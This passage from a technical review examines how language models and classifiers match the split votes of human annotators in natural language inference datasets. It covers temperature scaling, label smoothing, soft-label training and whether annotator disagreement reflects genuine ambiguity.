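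Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The average correlation between two models' errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456, and the accuracy of the nine models' majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Five of the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested also lost accuracy on MNLI after reasoning. If an evaluator polls several models to approximate the spread of human opinion, reasoning seems to make their answers less varied.

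### Text and images

Models may match the votes poorly partly because disputed items are harder to predict, whatever the model or kind of input. A dataset from November 2026 suggests that the input matters too. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues asked five people to judge each hypothesis from 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled neutral, first against the caption and then against the photo that the caption describes. The average entropy of the votes was 0.47 bits for captions and 0.54 for photos, a difference that could be due to chance.

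The 13 open vision-language models in the study did much worse on the photos than on the captions. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, fell from 82.8% accuracy on captions to 55.3% on photos, where it recognized 87.7% of the entailments but only 34.2% of the contradictions. The models' probabilities were also farther from the votes for photos, even though people disagreed about as much on both. The models were generally less certain about the photos, but their uncertainty only weakly followed the annotators'. Riedler and colleagues chose the items for their sensitivity to the change from text to image rather than sampling SNLI at random, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about NLI in general.

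### The missing KL figures

As of December 2026, no published study reports an individual commercial model's KL divergence from the votes separately for each entropy group or agreement pattern. The studies that cover recent models use other measures. Chan and colleagues report accuracy; Riedler and colleagues report accuracy, Jensen–Shannon distance and total variation; and *SHALA-LLM* (2026), which trains models on ambiguous labels, uses Jensen–Shannon distance and the Bhattacharyya coefficient (the sum over labels of √(*pq*), which is 1 for identical distributions). This is partly because many commercial services don't release the token probabilities needed to compute KL divergence.

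The appendix to Kohli's study comes closest to such a breakdown. It treats the nine models' labels on each MNLI item as nine votes and compares each label's share of those votes with its share of the hundred human votes. It divides the items into three groups by the entropy of the human votes.

| Human entropy | Items | Total variation distance | Symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 334 | 0.192 | 1.25 |
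| Middle third | 333 | 0.261 | 1.64 |
| Highest third | 333 | 0.345 | 2.42 |

Symmetric KL, which combines both directions of the divergence, depends heavily on how zeros are smoothed, because many labels get none of the nine votes. The total variation column is a safer guide. Some of the increase in that column is sampling noise, which is larger when opinions are divided. Nine people chosen at random would, on average, be about 0.07 away from the full vote on the headphones item (93 to 7), 0.14 on the parachute item (50 to 50) and 0.18 on the "Sorry" item. The panel's distances are about twice as large, and they grow by 0.15 from the clearest third of items to the most disputed. The noise grows by only 0.11 from the headphones item to the "Sorry" item, although three items give only a rough estimate for a thousand.

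The panel's disagreement also only weakly predicts where people disagree. The correlation between the entropy of the nine models' labels and the entropy of the human votes was 0.30. These figures describe the panel as a whole. A single model that spreads its probability well across the labels could do better than nine models that each give one label, but nobody has published a test of this.

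## Which changes bring a model closer to the votes, and on which items?

Classifiers trained on single labels are too certain where annotators disagree. Researchers have tried to correct this by flattening the probabilities of a finished classifier, averaging several classifiers, changing the training labels, or showing a language model some annotators' reasons. Nearly all of these changes lower the average KL divergence. But the average can fall either because a model has learned which items people dispute or because it has become less certain about everything. Scoring groups of items separately helps distinguish these two causes.

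### Softening a finished classifier

The simplest remedies date from 2021 and 2022. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, trained RoBERTa-large on SNLI and MNLI and compared four of them:

- **Temperature scaling** divides all the raw scores by one number. Zhou and colleagues chose the number that gave the lowest KL on 100 ChaosNLI items and tested it on the others.
- **A deep ensemble** trains several copies of the classifier from different random starts and averages their probabilities.
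- **Monte Carlo dropout** needs only one classifier. Dropout switches off a random tenth of the network's units at each training step. Zhou and colleagues left it on at prediction time, ran each item through the network several times and averaged the results.
- **Distillation** uses the temperature-scaled classifier to give every training pair a distribution, then trains a new classifier on those distributions.

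| | SNLI part: KL | Accuracy | MNLI part: KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.466 | 78.6% | 0.802 | 63.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.421 | 79.4% | 0.732 | 62.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.329 | 78.5% | 0.581 | 62.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, tuned rate | 0.215 | 74.7% | 0.330 | 49.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.173 | 78.6% | 0.187 | 63.2% |
| Distillation | 0.180 | 78.4% | 0.188 | 63.7% |
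| Uniform guess | 0.546 | 53.7% | 0.356 | 46.3% |

On the MNLI part, neither the ensemble nor standard dropout beat the uniform guess. The ensemble's copies probably resemble each other too much, since they all start from the same pretrained network. Switching off more units helped, but the classifier then chose the majority label only half the time. Temperature scaling did best and needs the least computation.

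Fitting the temperature to vote shares requires votes for only a few items. With 10 items instead of 100, the KL on the MNLI part rose only from 0.187 to 0.194. When Zhou and colleagues fitted the temperature to majority labels instead, the KL was 0.370, worse than the uniform guess. A temperature fitted to majority labels makes the model's confidence match how often it is right, rather than how the annotators' votes are split.

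Fitting the temperature on the test items improved the KL only from 0.1873 to 0.1872, so no other single temperature would do noticeably better. The second group of annotators scored 0.038. The rest of the gap comes from errors that a single temperature can't correct, as in one MNLI item. The premise says that a professor began her career by clerking for a federal judge, and the hypothesis says that her career benefited from it. The votes were 33% entailment, 66% neutral and 1% contradiction. Temperature scaling gave 30.6%, 59.0% and 10.4%, so contradiction got about ten times its share of the votes. Dropout gave 16.2%, 83.6% and 0.2%, which is close to the votes on contradiction but too high on neutral. Temperature scaling still has the lower KL, 0.075 against 0.095 for dropout, because extra probability on an unpopular label raises the KL only by leaving less for the other labels.

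Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, found the same side effect across a test set of 500 items. They also tried taking a fixed amount of probability from the top label after training and spreading it equally over all three labels, with the amount set so that the average entropy of the predictions matched that of the votes. On the MNLI part, this smoothing cut KL from 0.799 to 0.347, and temperature scaling cut it to 0.324. Neither changed the accuracy. But people rarely split between entailment and contradiction. The smaller of those two shares averaged 0.03 in the votes, and smoothing raised it from 0.02 to 0.06 in the predictions. The smoothed classifier was also not confident about any item, although annotators nearly agreed on many.

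Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*, argued from results of this kind that a well-calibrated model has already captured the distribution of human opinion, so researchers could save the cost of collecting many votes per item.

### Why hedging everywhere lowers the mean

Suppose a model always gives its top label the probability *t* and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Let *s* be the share of votes for the top label, averaged over all items. The mean KL is then

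−*s* ln *t* − (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *t*)/2) − (average entropy of the votes)

This is lowest at *t* = *s*. The best fixed confidence is the average share of annotators who agree with the model. It is one number for the whole dataset, so it contains no information about any particular item.

Lowering *t* from 0.95 to 0.7 adds 0.305*s* to an item's KL and subtracts 1.792(1 − *s*), where *s* is the top label's share of the votes. The KL therefore falls on every item where that share is less than about 85%. It rises by 0.305 on a unanimous item and falls by 0.743 on the parachute item, where the votes split 50–50. In the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, no label has more than 80 votes on 1,310 of the 1,599 items, so the change helps on at least 82% of the items. On the full development sets, where most votes are unanimous or nearly so, it would probably hurt more items than it helped.

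The same change worsens the unanimous item's total variation distance by 0.25 and improves the parachute item's by only 0.125. KL penalizes false certainty more than needless doubt, but total variation does the opposite in this example.

That difference helps explain why temperature scaling looks much less impressive in the results of Baan and colleagues. It sharply reduced RoBERTa's expected calibration error on the SNLI part, but the mean total variation distance from the votes only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Their error histograms show fewer very bad predictions after scaling, but also fewer that matched the votes almost exactly.

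In 2024, Pavlovic and Poesio found a similar trade-off when they sampled GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to questions about offensive language at different temperatures. Raising the temperature from almost zero to 2 improved the Manhattan distance from 0.51 to 0.44 on a dataset where annotators were unanimous on 42% of the texts, but worsened it from 0.15 to 0.20 on one where they were unanimous on 86%.

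### Label smoothing against real votes

Kohli (2026) tested the claim that softening can replace votes and reported the scores by level of disagreement. Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa on part of ChaosNLI and tested it on 467 other items. Three kinds of training label matter here.

Ordinary training gives the majority label a target of 1 and the others 0. Label smoothing takes a share α of that target and spreads it evenly:

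target for label *k* = (1 − α) × (1 if *k* is the majority label, otherwise 0) + α/3

Label smoothing with α = 0.3 gives the majority label 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, whether the vote was 98–2 or 50–50. With α = 0.5, the targets are 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. Soft-label training uses the actual shares of the hundred votes. Smoothing needs no extra votes, so soft labels are worth paying for only if they do better than smoothing with the best α.

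The table shows the KL divergence for the test items, sorted into thirds by the entropy of the votes. It also shows the entropy correlation, which measures whether the model's uncertainty rises and falls with the annotators'. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| | Lowest entropy | Middle | Highest entropy | All items | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
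| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft labels | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing at 0.3 improves the mean by 0.049. The clearest third of items gets slightly worse, and the gain comes from the rest, mostly the most disputed ones. The three groups have identical scores at 0.3 but differ again at 0.5, so the match depends on the strength of the smoothing and doesn't show that the model handles clear and disputed items equally well.

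At 0.5, the pattern of ordinary training reverses. The classifier scores best on the items where people disagree most, and there it beats even the classifier trained on real votes (0.143 against 0.167). On the clearest third of items, its error is more than twice the error with soft labels. An evaluator who looked only at disputed items would choose this model. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar reversal in 2021 when they smoothed predictions beyond the point where the average entropies matched. The Jensen–Shannon score kept improving and became better on the disputed items than on the clear ones.

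Soft labels beat ordinary training in every group. The improvement on the clearest third, from 0.158 to 0.121, makes sense because the original five annotators disagreed even on these ChaosNLI items, which usually have some dissenting votes. On unanimous items a soft label is the same as a majority label, so the advantage should disappear.

The entropy correlation separates the methods more sharply than KL does. It stayed between 0.446 and 0.489 at all five smoothing strengths Kohli tried, from 0.05 to 0.5, and reached 0.643 with soft labels. Smoothing gives every item's target the same entropy, so a classifier can't learn from the training labels which items are more disputed. The correlation is still about 0.45 under smoothing because even ordinary training leaves a classifier somewhat less certain on harder items.

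Temperature scaling didn't close the gap either. After Kohli fitted a temperature to the votes on the validation items, the best smoothed classifier reached a KL of 0.161 and a correlation of 0.494. In a similar test, the soft-label classifier's KL fell from 0.135 to 0.127, and its correlation barely changed. For the classifier with ordinary training, Kohli fitted the temperature to majority labels, the method that failed for Zhou and colleagues, and KL fell only from 0.226 to 0.212. That result doesn't show how well ordinary training could do with a temperature fitted to votes.

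Kohli also splits the soft Brier score, the mean squared difference between predictions and vote shares, into three parts. *Reliability* is the error that remains when predictions of similar size are averaged together (lower is better). *Resolution* measures how well the predictions separate labels with many votes from labels with few (higher is better). The third part depends only on the votes. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing at 0.3 cut the reliability error from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution, which went from 0.160 to 0.161. Soft labels gave a reliability error of 0.005 and a resolution of 0.171. Kohli describes resolution as close to zero for a model with the same uncertainty on every item, which can't be right, because the smoothed classifier scores 0.161. A model gets most of its resolution by putting its probability on the right label, so the entropy correlation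 is a cleaner test of whether it distinguishes disputed items from the rest.

Soft labels still beat the best smoothing when Kohli scored the classifiers against 20 held-out annotators, with a KL of 0.171 against 0.212 and a correlation of 0.577 against 0.417. This check matters because the soft-label classifier may have an unfair advantage in the original test, since it trains to minimize the same KL that the test measures, on votes from the same pool of people. Soft labels also beat the best smoothing on both measures in all nine combinations of data split and training run. With a different classifier, RoBERTa-large, the correlation was 0.615 for soft labels and 0.364 for smoothing at 0.3.

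The conclusion of Wang and colleagues is only partly right. Calibration without extra votes can bring the average prediction much closer to the votes, but in Kohli's tests it barely improved a classifier's ability to identify the disputed items.

### What soft labels need

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues asked whether votes are worth buying when the budget is fixed. They removed 10,000 singly labelled pairs from the training data and added 1,000 ChaosNLI items with ten votes each. After they fine-tuned RoBERTa on these items, its KL on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI was 0.179, against 0.324 for temperature scaling. Its accuracy against the majority of the hundred votes rose from 60.4% to 69.0%, which softening can't achieve, but its accuracy against the original majority labels fell from 67.0% to 64.6%. Adding smoothing didn't consistently help.

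The trade was less attractive with a budget of only 15,000 labels. KL still improved, but the Jensen–Shannon score on the SNLI part got worse, from 0.264 to 0.293, probably because the classifier had seen too few different sentences. The researchers also tested which items to collect votes for, 100 at a time. The items that a classifier learns most easily were the least useful, but the differences were small. Their follow-up, *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, extends the approach to training sets that mix unlabeled items with items that have one or several labels. It reports its largest additional gains for small budgets and for data from a new domain.

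Soft labels can't make up for a weak classifier. Singh and colleagues kept a general-purpose text encoder fixed and trained only a small network on top of it. On ChaosNLI, soft labels reduced KL from 0.367 to 0.319 and raised the entropy correlation from 0.130 to 0.284, but accuracy was only 55%. The KL reduction is 13%, well below the 32% average in the paper's abstract. The 32% figure matches the result for the paper's image dataset alone. In Kohli's experiments, a DeBERTa without earlier NLI training reached a correlation of 0.497 when trained on soft labels, about the same as the version with earlier NLI training reached when trained on majority labels.

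### Showing a model a few explanations

A large language model can use information about annotators without further training. In 2024, Chen, Wang and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B the explanations that four linguists had written for their labels on 341 MNLI items, the VariErr data. One version of the prompt included only the explanations. Another added the linguist's label to the end of each explanation, because the models sometimes treated "the text does not mention this" as a reason for contradiction instead of neutral. The table shows the KL divergence from the hundred crowd votes when the researchers gave the models one explanation at a time and averaged the results.

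| | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.434 | 0.231 |
| Explanations only | 0.310 | 0.226 |
| Explanations with labels | 0.217 | 0.214 |

(The uniform guess scores 0.364 on these items.)

Mixtral improved greatly and Llama 3 hardly at all. Much of Mixtral's gain came from the labels. A model that reads "so I choose neutral" will probably favor neutral, and averaging four such answers gives something close to a softened version of the four linguists' vote shares. The raw label shares have a much worse KL, but mainly because they contain many zeros. By total variation distance, the linguists' shares score 0.296, Mixtral 0.232 and Llama 3 0.254, so the models still improved on the linguists' shares. A stricter test would compare the models with the linguists' votes after Dirichlet smoothing.

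The two models ended with almost equal KL scores, but their predictions were not equally useful for training classifiers. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned small classifiers on the predictions for the 341 items and tested them on other ChaosNLI items. These are the results for RoBERTa-base. Weighted F1, like accuracy, measures how well the classifier predicts the majority label.

| Training labels for the 341 items | Weighted F1 | KL |
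|---|---|---|
| Hundred crowd votes | 0.650 | 0.20 |
| Original five votes | 0.604 | 0.29 |
| Four linguists' labels | 0.589 | 0.59 |
| Mixtral, no explanations | 0.472 | 0.38 |
| Mixtral, explanations with labels | 0.576 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3, no explanations | 0.535 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3, explanations with labels | 0.621 | 0.26 |

(The paper prints KL values a third as large. In every row, its cross-entropy minus three times its KL is about 0.74, the average entropy of the votes, so its software must have averaged over the three labels instead of adding them up. The table corrects for this.)

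With explanations, Llama 3 produced better training labels than Mixtral, and both models produced better labels than they did without explanations. The original five votes worked almost as well as Llama 3's labels, though, and require neither expert explanations nor a large model.

The researchers use distance correlation to explain why similar KL scores can hide such differences. It measures whether items whose votes are far apart also get predictions that are far apart. The uniform guess scores 0 because its prediction never changes. With explanations and labels, Mixtral scored 0.709 and Llama 3 scored 0.802. Like the entropy correlation, distance correlation identifies a model that gets a good mean by hedging, but it also depends on which labels receive the probability.

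### Reinforcement learning on the votes

*SHALA-LLM* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on soft labels through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training favours those with the highest reward. In each answer, the model writes a percentage for each label. The reward is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between these percentages and the votes, multiplied by the entropy of the votes, scaled from 0 to 1. The entropy factor is meant to make disputed items count for more. The table shows the results on ChaosNLI.

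| | Jensen–Shannon distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for matching the votes | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Same, weighted by disagreement | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Rewarding the majority label made the model more accurate but moved its probabilities further from the votes, as single-label training did for the classifiers. This happened mainly on disputed items. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.970 on the clearest items but 0.693 on the most disputed, below the untrained model's 0.844. For the models rewarded for matching the votes, distance did not decline significantly as disagreement increased.

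The weighting by disagreement probably matters less than the table suggests. The training method subtracts the average reward for an item from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Every answer to an item has the same weight, so the weight cancels, except for a tiny constant. The weighting would change training only for unanimous items, whose weight is zero. If the software follows the published formulas, the improvement from 0.192 to 0.181 may be ordinary variation between training runs. On a dataset of emotions in text, the weighted version did worse than the unweighted one, with a distance of 0.465 against 0.449.

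*SHALA-LLM* compares its distances with those of earlier methods. Its distance is 0.173 on the MNLI part, better than the 0.197 that Zhou and colleagues got by distillation in 2021, and 0.191 on the SNLI part, worse than their 0.181. The test items and models differ, so small differences mean little, but a much newer model with a more demanding training method does not clearly outperform a classifier with a well-chosen temperature.

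### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

LeWiDi-2025, the third edition of a shared task on learning with disagreements, compared different approaches from 15 teams on the same test items. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and NLI. The organisers, Leonardelli and colleagues, asked teams to predict both the distribution of labels on each item and the label each annotator would choose.

The NLI track used 500 VariErr items. Because annotators could choose several labels, the score is the Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual yes-or-no distributions for each label, averaged over labels and items. Suppose two of four annotators accept entailment for an item, two accept neutral and none accept contradiction. A prediction of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 is off by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Each error counts twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so the item scores (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.333.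 The penalty grows in proportion to the error, so giving zero probability to an answer that some annotators chose does far less damage than under the cross-entropy used in earlier editions, and there is less to gain from hedging.

| System | NLI score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| twinhter | 0.233 |
| Uncertain (Mis)Takes | 0.308 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.356 |
| DeMeVa | 0.382 |
| Opt-ICL | 0.449 |
| Most frequent distribution for every item | 0.595 |
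| Random guess | 0.676 |

The organisers declared the top two systems tied because their scores on individual items did not differ significantly. The best score means that the predicted share for a label was off by about 0.12 on average.

The winning team, twinhter, trained a BERT classifier on pairs of a text and an annotator, so that it learned how each of the four annotators labels. The classifier also took the annotators' explanations as input. Explanations often reveal the label, so if those for the test items were also available, the task was considerably easier than predicting votes from the sentences alone.

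In *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025*, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) had a language model write 128 explanations for each item, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups for each label. A second model combined these entropies with the text to predict the vote shares. The idea is that if two labels are both reasonable, the arguments for them shouldn't contradict each other.

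Opt-ICL, which gave a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, won the competition overall but was well behind on NLI. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so a system could do well by learning the habits of those four people. The scores don't show how such a system would do with new annotators. The published ranking averages over all items, so it also doesn't show whether the winners were better on the disputed items or on the clear ones.

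## Does annotator disagreement measure ambiguity?

A model that matches the votes has predicted how people disagree about an item, but it may not have detected an ambiguity. People also disagree about sentences that have only one reading. They may differ about what is likely, how much evidence "definitely" requires or what the instructions ask, and some of them make mistakes. A sentence can also have two readings and still get a nearly unanimous vote, because almost everyone settles on the same one.

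### Five causes of a split vote

Jiang and de Marneffe studied why annotators disagreed on 450 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and 60 MNLI items without a majority label. They sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories in three classes: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the instructions, and annotators' habits. The first class includes both sentences that have several readings and sentences that leave a fact open, so the table splits their examples into five causes.

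| Cause | Premise | Hypothesis | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several readings | A park got Corbett's name after India became independent | "The park used to be named after Corbett." | E36 N34 C30 |
| Uncertainty about the world | A speaker calls something absurd, and "Sir James nodded again" | Sir James finds it absurd too | E63 N35 C2 |
| Different thresholds | "And here, current history adds a major point." | "Current American history adds a major point." | E32 N67 C1 |
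| Unclear instructions | "Where is art?" | "What is the place of virtue?" | E1 N59 C40 |
| Error | A phrase sounds convincing "in the mouths of the white townsfolk" | The townsfolk think it sounds convincing | E68 N27 C5 |

The park was named after Corbett at some point, so the hypothesis is true of the past. But "used to" suggests that the name has since changed, and nothing in the premise indicates that. The entropy of the votes is 1.096 nats, almost the maximum. The words about Sir James have one plain meaning, but annotators differ about whether a nod shows agreement.

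In the third item, the hypothesis adds one word, and a third of the annotators accepted it anyway. Whether people accept an addition depends on what is added. On another item, 97 of 100 accepted a hypothesis that added "said the report", but only 7 accepted one that added "all year round" to a statement about hiring windsurfing equipment. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook an addition more easily when it is marginal to the sentence's main point. Some people are also stricter in general. Hong and colleagues compared the four VariErr annotators, who all worked on the same 500 items, and found that one chose neutral for 44% of their labels and another for nearly 60%.

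Questions are neither true nor false, and the instructions don't cover them, so annotators had to invent a rule for the fourth item. In the last item, the sentences share most of their words, which tends to attract votes for entailment. Most annotators chose entailment, which may be a mistake because the premise doesn't report what the townsfolk think. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, also consider this pattern more likely to be error than a difference in interpretation.

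Of the 450 ChaosNLI items, 165 involve a probable but uncertain inference like the one about Sir James, 124 depend on the meaning of particular words, 75 on whether two expressions refer to the same thing, and 51 on small additions. No other category covers more than 24 items, and an item can belong to several categories. Linguists inferred these causes from the sentences without asking the voters, whose actual reasons may differ.

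Many of these items drew little disagreement. At least 80 of 100 annotators chose the same label on 18% of the items with a doubtful word and on 25% of those with a small addition. In one item, the truth of the hypothesis depends on whether it refers to the time before or after a product's release, yet 90 annotators chose entailment. ChaosNLI includes only items on which five earlier annotators had split three to two or worse, so ambiguity that produces little disagreement is probably more common in the full corpora.

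### What does a 63% share mean?

Jiang and de Marneffe argue that a vote share can have two meanings. On the Sir James item, it may express how likely the hypothesis is to be true. On the product-release item, readers who assume the later time are sure of the answer, so the share mostly reflects how many readers assumed it.

The first interpretation needs a further assumption. Suppose all hundred annotators thought it 70% likely that Sir James agreed, but wanted 90% before saying "definitely". They would all vote neutral. A split of 63 to 35 shows that annotators differed in their beliefs or their thresholds, but it need not match anyone's estimate of the probability. A model's probabilities need the same caution, because they can express either doubt about the right label or a forecast of the votes.

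### AmbiEnt: rewriting a sentence for each reading

One way to test for ambiguity is to write out each reading and check whether the disagreement goes away. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset for this called AmbiEnt. It has 1,645 premise-hypothesis pairs, each with a set of one or more labels. The 35.2% of pairs with more than one label also have a rewritten sentence for each label.

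The researchers wrote or collected 142 of the pairs themselves. For the rest, they started from items on which two annotators had disagreed, asked a language model (InstructGPT) to write similar pairs, and kept the pairs for which a classifier gave at least 5% probability to more than one label. Two of 37 linguistics students then labelled each pair, and one of the researchers merged their answers. The dataset is rich in ambiguity by design, so 35.2% is not an estimate of how common ambiguity is in ordinary text.

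Nine crowd workers reviewed each ambiguous pair. They first chose a single label for the original pair, then judged whether each proposed interpretation was a possible meaning of the ambiguous sentence, and finally labelled the pair again with each interpretation in place of that sentence. Agreement on the original pairs was barely above chance, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.12, and rose to 0.67 after rewriting.

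| Disputed wording | Hypothesis in brief | Original votes | First rewriting | Second rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" | It was not hit | N7 C2 | "I'm worried": N9 | "I'm sorry to share that": C9 |
| More "interesting seminars" next quarter | There will be "more interesting seminars" | E7 N2 | More seminars that are interesting: E9 | Seminars that are more interesting: N9 |
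| "John and Anna are married" | They are not a couple | N5 C4 | Both married: N7 E2 | Married to each other: C9 |
| A wedding "next December", said in March | The wedding is next year | E3 N2 C4 | December next year: E9 | The coming December: C9 |

The cat item is the clearest case. Seven of nine workers took "I'm afraid" as worry and two took it as bad news, and each rewriting brought all nine together. A formula that Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, use for the answers of language models makes this precise:

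H(*Y* | *x*) = I(*Y*; *C* | *x*) + E[H(*Y* | *x*, *c*)]

The left side is the entropy of the answers *Y* to an input *x*. The first term on the right is the entropy removed by specifying the reading *C*, and the second is the average entropy that remains. For the cat item, the votes have an entropy of 0.530 nats, which falls to zero after rewriting, so all the disagreement comes from the two readings.

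The John and Anna pair also has a 7–2 vote, but only after rewriting. Two workers chose entailment when the premise described John and Anna as "both married", presumably because people seldom say that of a husband and wife. This vote has the same entropy as the original cat vote, 0.530 nats, although it did not come from two readings, as the cat vote did. In the wedding item, neither rewriting explains the two votes for neutral. Those workers may have noticed both meanings of "next December" and decided that neither answer was definite. If so, workers can vote neutral to report an ambiguity, although the vote distribution records this as a third opinion.

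Higher agreement after rewriting does not prove that the original was ambiguous. Changing "Sir James nodded" to "Sir James nodded in agreement" would also raise agreement, but by adding a fact the story left out. The second step guards against this by asking workers whether the rewriting is a possible meaning of the sentence. They accepted 96.7% of the true interpretations, but also 46.7% of the distractors, which were made by machine-translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. The 46.7% rate suggests that workers were generous, though not necessarily careless, since some distractors were probably faithful paraphrases.

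### AmbiEnt's KL ranking test

Liu, Wu and colleagues also report a KL score, which has nothing to do with votes or labels. It compares two distributions over the text that a language model might write next. If *a* is the ambiguous sentence and *d* one of its interpretations, the model writes 100 continuations *c* of *d*, and the average of

log P(*c* | *d*) − log P(*c* | *a*)

estimates the KL divergence from the continuations of *d* to those of *a*. It is small if the model finds the continuations of that interpretation nearly as natural after the ambiguous sentence.

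If a model recognizes both readings, this divergence should be small for each. If it treats the ambiguous sentence as a mixture, with weight *w* on reading *d*, then P(*c* | *a*) is at least *w* P(*c* | *d*), so the divergence can't exceed ln(1/*w*). For a weight of 2/9, the limit is 1.50 nats. A sentence with a different meaning has no such limit. The researchers made one for each item by replacing a noun, for example "school" with "library", and counted how often this distractor had a larger divergence than every true interpretation. By chance, this would happen on 32.8% of items.

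FLAN-T5, the smallest model, scored 81.0%, compared with 75.7% for GPT-3 and 68.9% for LLaMA 65B. A high score here is hard to interpret, because FLAN-T5 was among the weakest models on other tests of ambiguity and because the likelihood of a continuation depends on its style as well as its meaning.

### Later model scores on AmbiEnt

In the original 2023 evaluation, human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts to write out a sentence's possible interpretations, compared with 89.7% of the interpretations in the dataset. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76% of pairs of interpretations, agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second.

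*Correct-Detect* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whether premises from part of AmbiEnt were ambiguous. The models recognized between 0% and 21% of the ambiguous cases and otherwise answered as in an ordinary NLI task. GPT-4o recognized 0% with one prompt and 21% with another, and its accuracy on unambiguous cases was 74% and 69%, respectively. *Trick or Neat* (2025) also prompts models directly, on syntactic, lexical and phonological ambiguity, and calls ambiguity a persistent challenge for them.

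Lee and colleagues report the best detection results so far on AmbiEnt, using a system of several language models. One model finds the ambiguous phrases, another writes possible clarifications, a third answers the question under each combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups answers with the same meaning. The system then computes how much entropy the clarifications remove and divides the total among the phrases. A low score for one model answering one direct question therefore doesn't mean that language models lack the information needed to detect ambiguity. Results from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also weak evidence about current models, because both are more than two years old.

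### Do experts settle disputed items?

If careless voting caused most disagreement, careful readers should usually agree about disputed items. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) tested this on a small scale in *WANLI*. Their dataset has 107,885 pairs, most of them written by GPT-3 and labelled by two crowd workers each. The workers had passed a qualification test and had detailed guidelines on presuppositions, conditionals, questions and shared reference, so their instructions had smaller gaps than those for SNLI or MNLI. Two of the researchers separately labelled 80 items on which the workers had disagreed, and they agreed with each other on 49%. On 12% of the items, the four labels from workers and researchers included entailment, neutral and contradiction.

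Two people who tossed a coin between the disputed labels would agree half the time, so a third opinion would have been of little use. The researchers conclude that the disagreement often comes from true ambiguity rather than careless labelling. The result is better evidence against careless labelling than for true ambiguity. Some of their printed examples have two readings, such as a proverb about heat and kitchens that can be literal or figurative. Other examples depend on where annotators set a threshold. One premise reports that a city became beautiful after rebuilding that followed a disaster, and the hypothesis is that the disaster made the city better. The dispute is over whether indirect consequences count.

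### VariErr: asking annotators to judge their own labels

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) looks for errors directly. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and explained each label they chose, which gave 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgements. A label counts as an error for an item if everyone who chose it later rejected their own explanation.

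In one item, the premise is that people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence there, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One also chose entailment, but the explanation given, about a speaker who doesn't understand, has no connection to the sentences. In the second round, all four annotators rejected that explanation, including the one who wrote it.

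Agreement on labels (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.35 before review. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that the annotators who gave them still accepted on review, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other annotators accepted. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 and 1.28 respectively, so real variation remained after both kinds of review.

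The paper reports self-identified errors on 37.6% of the items. This must be the share of items on which someone rejected at least one of their own explanations, because under the stricter definition the annotators rejected only 129 of 878 labels, which can affect at most 26% of the items. Some rejections may be changes of mind, since the annotators had just read other people's arguments. In an item about the price of newspaper inserts, one annotator chose contradiction because the premise gives a price of 5 or 6 cents and the hypothesis gives $5. That annotator later rejected the label, but two others accepted the explanation.

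The number of votes a label receives is a poor guide to whether it is an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 voters had chosen them. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. GPT-4, which could read the explanations for the labels, found 46 errors in its own top 100. An evaluator who deletes rare labels to clean up the data would therefore delete more valid labels than errors.

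### Logical words and photographs

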